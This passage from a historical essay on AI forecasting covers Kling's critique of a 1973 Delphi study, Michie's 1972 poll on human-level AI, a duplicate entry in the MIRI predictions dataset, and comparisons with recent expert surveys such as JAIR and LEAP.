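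Kling applied the argument to the diagnostician, which the panel had rated highly. The middle and upper classes could easily get good medical care, but many poor and rural Americans went without it. Drawing on an analysis by the sociologist Robert Alford, Kling argued that costly equipment would mostly strengthen research hospitals and the medical industry in their contest with independent doctors. He expected any improvement to take a long time to reach the people who most needed it. Nine months later, in IEEE Spectrum, the authors nevertheless repeated the promise of better care for remote patients without discussing who would pay.

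Kling's other example was a new system from the company Mead for finding legal precedents. It could have helped lawyers who had no large library nearby, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only the bigger firms could afford it. Kling suggested a public subsidy like the one that had brought electricity to the countryside. He expected computers to become cheap in the 1980s but doubted that this would help much, because gathering the data was a large part of the cost.

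He then turned to the study's methods. He announced two major flaws and listed three:

1. The questionnaire took some effects out of their setting. "Greater opportunity for censorship" does not specify who might censor whom, so experts could respond only with their general dislike of censorship. In the same way, "increased utility of data bases" sounds good until one asks whose data it is and who is using it.
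2. Judging such effects takes skill in sociology, politics and economics. Better databases give power to whoever uses them, and Kling expected public bureaucracies to gain power over individual citizens and over groups without technical knowledge. Such shifts could be large and hard to reverse.
3. The panel consisted of technologists, who might or might not be equally expert about society. A second panel of specialists in social assessment might have helped, though Kling accepted that the authors had limited funds.

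The third objection does the most damage to the study's social findings, because feedback between rounds can bring a panel closer to agreement but cannot supply knowledge that no member has. The first objection applies to only part of the 1974 article, which names the government when it reports the fear of monitoring but never identifies who would gain from concentrated decision-making.

Kling's own forecast has held up only in part. He assumed that AI would be too expensive for ordinary people to use, but many now use it free or for a small monthly fee. Building the strongest systems still costs so much that only a few companies can do it, which is closer to what he feared.

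### Testing the forecasts on jobs and companionship

The order taker is the clearest test of the forecasts about jobs, because call centre staff do much of the work it was meant to do. Chatbots now answer many of the questions that customers once asked those staff.

This fits the prediction that such machines would "probably" displace some workers, but it does not show that anyone lost a job. An employer can use a chatbot to reduce its staff or to let the same staff handle more customers. Even a fall in call centre employment would be weak evidence of displacement by chatbots, because call centres also lose work when customers use a website or companies cut costs.

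Jobs may also disappear without layoffs if employers hire fewer people, an effect that the word "displacement" does not suggest.

The first half of the 1974 expectation about companionship has come true. Companies now sell chatbots as friends and romantic partners. Replika, one of the best known, appeared in 2017.

The second half, that people would have less contact with each other, is still open. A one-time comparison of people who use such chatbots with people who don't could not settle it, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out an artificial friend. To measure a decline in contact, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and include older people, who are the most likely to receive the domestic and health care that the authors had in mind.

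## How later reviews of AI predictions treated the study

Later reviewers of AI forecasts have mostly used the IJCAI paper for a table reprinting the results of a 1972 poll by Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. Michie had asked when computers would match adult human intelligence. The reviewers wanted dates for that event, and the product forecasts in Firschein and colleagues' own Delphi study did not supply any.

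### The Michie survey

Michie first used his questionnaire in June 1972, at a small conference on the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history based on the conference archives, reports that Michie gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. He then sent the same questions to a larger group, which *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, describes as 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field.

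Michie asked his respondents how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence "at adult human level". He also asked when the field would produce significant industrial spin-offs, and when it and the study of the brain would begin to contribute to each other. When he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Michie presented the answers only as opinion, and wrote that no objective basis yet existed for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop.

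Of the respondents, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The first two groups total 59 per cent, so the median respondent chose the 50-year option, which gives 2022 when counted from 1972.

That date is more precise than the answers can support. The form apparently offered only five options, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected to wait 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. If the actual expectations of the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or roughly 2014.

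Sources give the number of respondents as either 63 or 67. Michie's figure of 67 is the number of people in the poll. The most likely explanation for 63 is that four of them skipped the question about human-level AI. Michie wrote "of those replying" about the takeover question, which suggests that some people left questions blank, but he does not give a count for each question. The percentages fit either total to within one point, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

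### The duplicate entry

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95. Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median expert's date for a group of experts. A poll of 67 computer scientists could therefore count as a single data point, with the same weight as one journalist's guess.

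The MIRI dataset listed the Michie survey and, separately, a survey under the names of Firschein and Coles. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, concluded that the second entry "appears to be an accidental duplicate" of the first. She noted that Firschein and Coles mention Michie's survey in their paper. AI Impacts' page *Michie Survey* reproduces the table from the IJCAI paper beside Michie's graph and likewise concludes that both appear to show the same data.

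How the mistake happened is not documented, but Muehlhauser found that the compilers had often worked without the original publications, and that secondary sources on AI predictions often differ from the primary ones. Someone who knew only that a 1973 paper by Firschein and Coles contained survey results could easily have assumed the results were Firschein and Coles's own.

One extra entry among 95 made little difference overall. It mattered more for the early years, since the dataset had only eleven other predictions from before 1980 besides Michie's. If Armstrong applied his rule for groups to both entries, the duplicate added a second forecast of about 2022 and made early researchers look slightly less optimistic. AI Impacts later removed duplicates and summaries of large surveys, among other entries. Either rule would have excluded the Firschein–Coles entry. AI Impacts also added some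 predictions that the compilers had missed. With these changes, the dataset had 65 predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

Luke Muehlhauser correctly credited the poll to Michie in his September 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was studying the risks of AI. He cited the IJCAI paper for the poll's results because it was easier to read than Michie's own presentation, which showed the estimates only as curves on a graph. He too used the paper for this table and did not use its product dates.

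### What the reviewers concluded about early optimism

Armstrong and Sotala were the most critical of forecasters in general. They found gaps of fifty years between expert predictions, and no visible difference between predictions by experts and non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback.

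AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980 ten people forecast AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 40 years. By 2012 the first two groups would have been wrong, but the third group's forecasts would still be open. Failed forecasts therefore predict shorter waits, on average, than all the forecasts made at the same time. If they resemble a whole collection of old and new forecasts, the newer ones must include fewer long waits. The resemblance that worried Armstrong and Sotala is therefore a sign that forecasts had changed. However, when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found them much alike. The broader worry that forecasters had learned little may still be justified.

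Grace used Michie's poll to challenge the belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. The poll's median predicted wait of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys, and the third longest of the eleven surveys AI Impacts compared. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned MIRI dataset gave waits of less than 30 years, which seems to support the belief Grace challenged. But those were public statements, and people with exciting forecasts are more likely to make one. AI Impacts estimated that surveys give dates about a decade later than voluntary statements by similar people. Michie's poll also had about ten times as many respondents as the dataset had early predictions.

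Grace accepted that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the field's first years, but argued that they had moved to something like present-day views by 1972. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the answers in the poll could still have proved correct. The fifty-year answers have since proved wrong too, because no computer had reached adult human intelligence by the end of 2022. Only the 42 per cent who expected a longer wait could still be right.

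Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion after reading histories of AI and the original predictions. He dated the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 but thought that later writers had exaggerated it. For example, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many other errors. Other optimistic forecasts were genuine. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would grow explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultra-intelligent machine to about 1994. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier forecasts had visibly failed.

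He also warned against reading much into the MIRI dataset. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011–12. People collecting forecasts through other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

### Why the reviews do not score the products

All these conclusions concern human-level AI. The analysis could not have included the dates for products such as a talking typewriter, which can work perfectly without being able to do anything else. Armstrong and Sotala studied only predictions of a machine with human-comparable abilities, and AI Impacts deleted entries that were not about general AI.

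The distinction matters because Michie's median respondent expected to wait fifty years for general intelligence, while the Delphi panel expected prototypes of all nine illustrated products within about a dozen years. A researcher could consistently hold both views. But Grace's evidence of restraint does not cover specialised machines, and most of the panel's dates for those were decades too early. Michie's question about industrial spin-offs was closer to the subject of the Delphi study, but none of these reviews discusses the answers.

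Powell is an exception because she discusses the IJCAI paper itself, though as evidence of researchers' attitudes. Between 1973 and 1984, Michie proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on machine intelligence and its social implications, and the paper was the only preliminary reading he recommended. Powell notes the paper's "strong mood of optimism". She sees his choice as typical of AI researchers who preferred to treat social questions as matters for forecasting and measurement. She also thinks the study closely resembled Michie's own survey, although the two asked about different things.

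No published review appears to have scored the 1973 products one by one, as Albright did for the 1967 list of innovations. The vague dates may be part of the reason. Reviewers could also reasonably disagree about what counts as a universal game player or an automatic diagnostician.

### Comparison with recent expert surveys

Researchers still ask AI experts to predict dates, but their methods have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports a survey from October 2023. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that has answered monthly questionnaires since June 2025.

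| | 1973 Delphi study | JAIR survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 41 | 2,778 | 339 |
| Background | AI specialists | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy staff |
| Form of the forecasts | One rough date per product in the 1974 article | Three pairs of a year and a probability | Probabilities, or low, middle and high estimates |
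| Milestones | Short product descriptions | Described tasks, with a definition of "feasible" | Outcomes with written rules for judging them |
| Later checking | No rules in the 1974 article | Possible, but often needs judgement | Organisers score the forecasts |

The JAIR survey had almost 70 times as many participants as the Delphi study, drawn from six sources that included the IJCAI conference. Each person saw only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people judged each task, which is still six times the size of the 1973 panel. A larger sample reduces the influence of a few odd answers, but it does not correct a mistaken view shared by the whole profession.

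A single date also doesn't show how sure an expert is. Someone who answers "1980" may be almost certain, or may think the machine equally likely to arrive before or after that year. Grace and colleagues therefore asked half of their participants for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

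The two forms of the question produced different forecasts, though they should have agreed. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, participants who supplied the years reached a 50 per cent chance after 17 years, and those who supplied the probabilities reached it after 34. The name of the milestone mattered even more. With both forms combined, the survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but not in every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between two milestones that seem to describe nearly the same situation. Coles and his co-authors had also worried about wording, but their panel of 41 was too small to split into groups for a reliable test of its effect.

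For the 39 tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a suitable system within a year if it chose to. This definition separates technical progress from business decisions, as the 1973 study did by distinguishing prototype dates from commercial dates. Its drawback is that if no laboratory attempts a task, people may argue indefinitely about whether one could have succeeded, whereas anyone can see a working prototype.

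Murphy and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for such ambiguity, because forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. They tell their panel in advance how they will judge each outcome. The 1974 article, for example, predicted that some machines would provide companionship but did not specify how many people would use them. LEAP's median expert gave a figure that a later survey can check, predicting that 15 per cent of American adults would report using AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day by 2030, up from 6 per cent in 2025.

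LEAP also asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance. A quarter gave less than 30 per cent, and another quarter more than 81 per cent. Armstrong and Sotala had used one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when a new insight will come.

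Such answers can be scored if they are given as probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 60 per cent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and over many questions people do best by reporting what they really believe. Murphy and colleagues use scoring rules with this property and base part of the experts' payment on the results.

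Scores also help the organisers avoid the problem of self-rated expertise that troubled the Delphi authors, because they can see who has been accurate instead of asking experts how much they know. They plan to test whether people who do well on short-term questions hold different views about the distant future. Scoring still depends on clear questions, which remain hard to write. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about the use of AI in schools because too many participants had misunderstood it.
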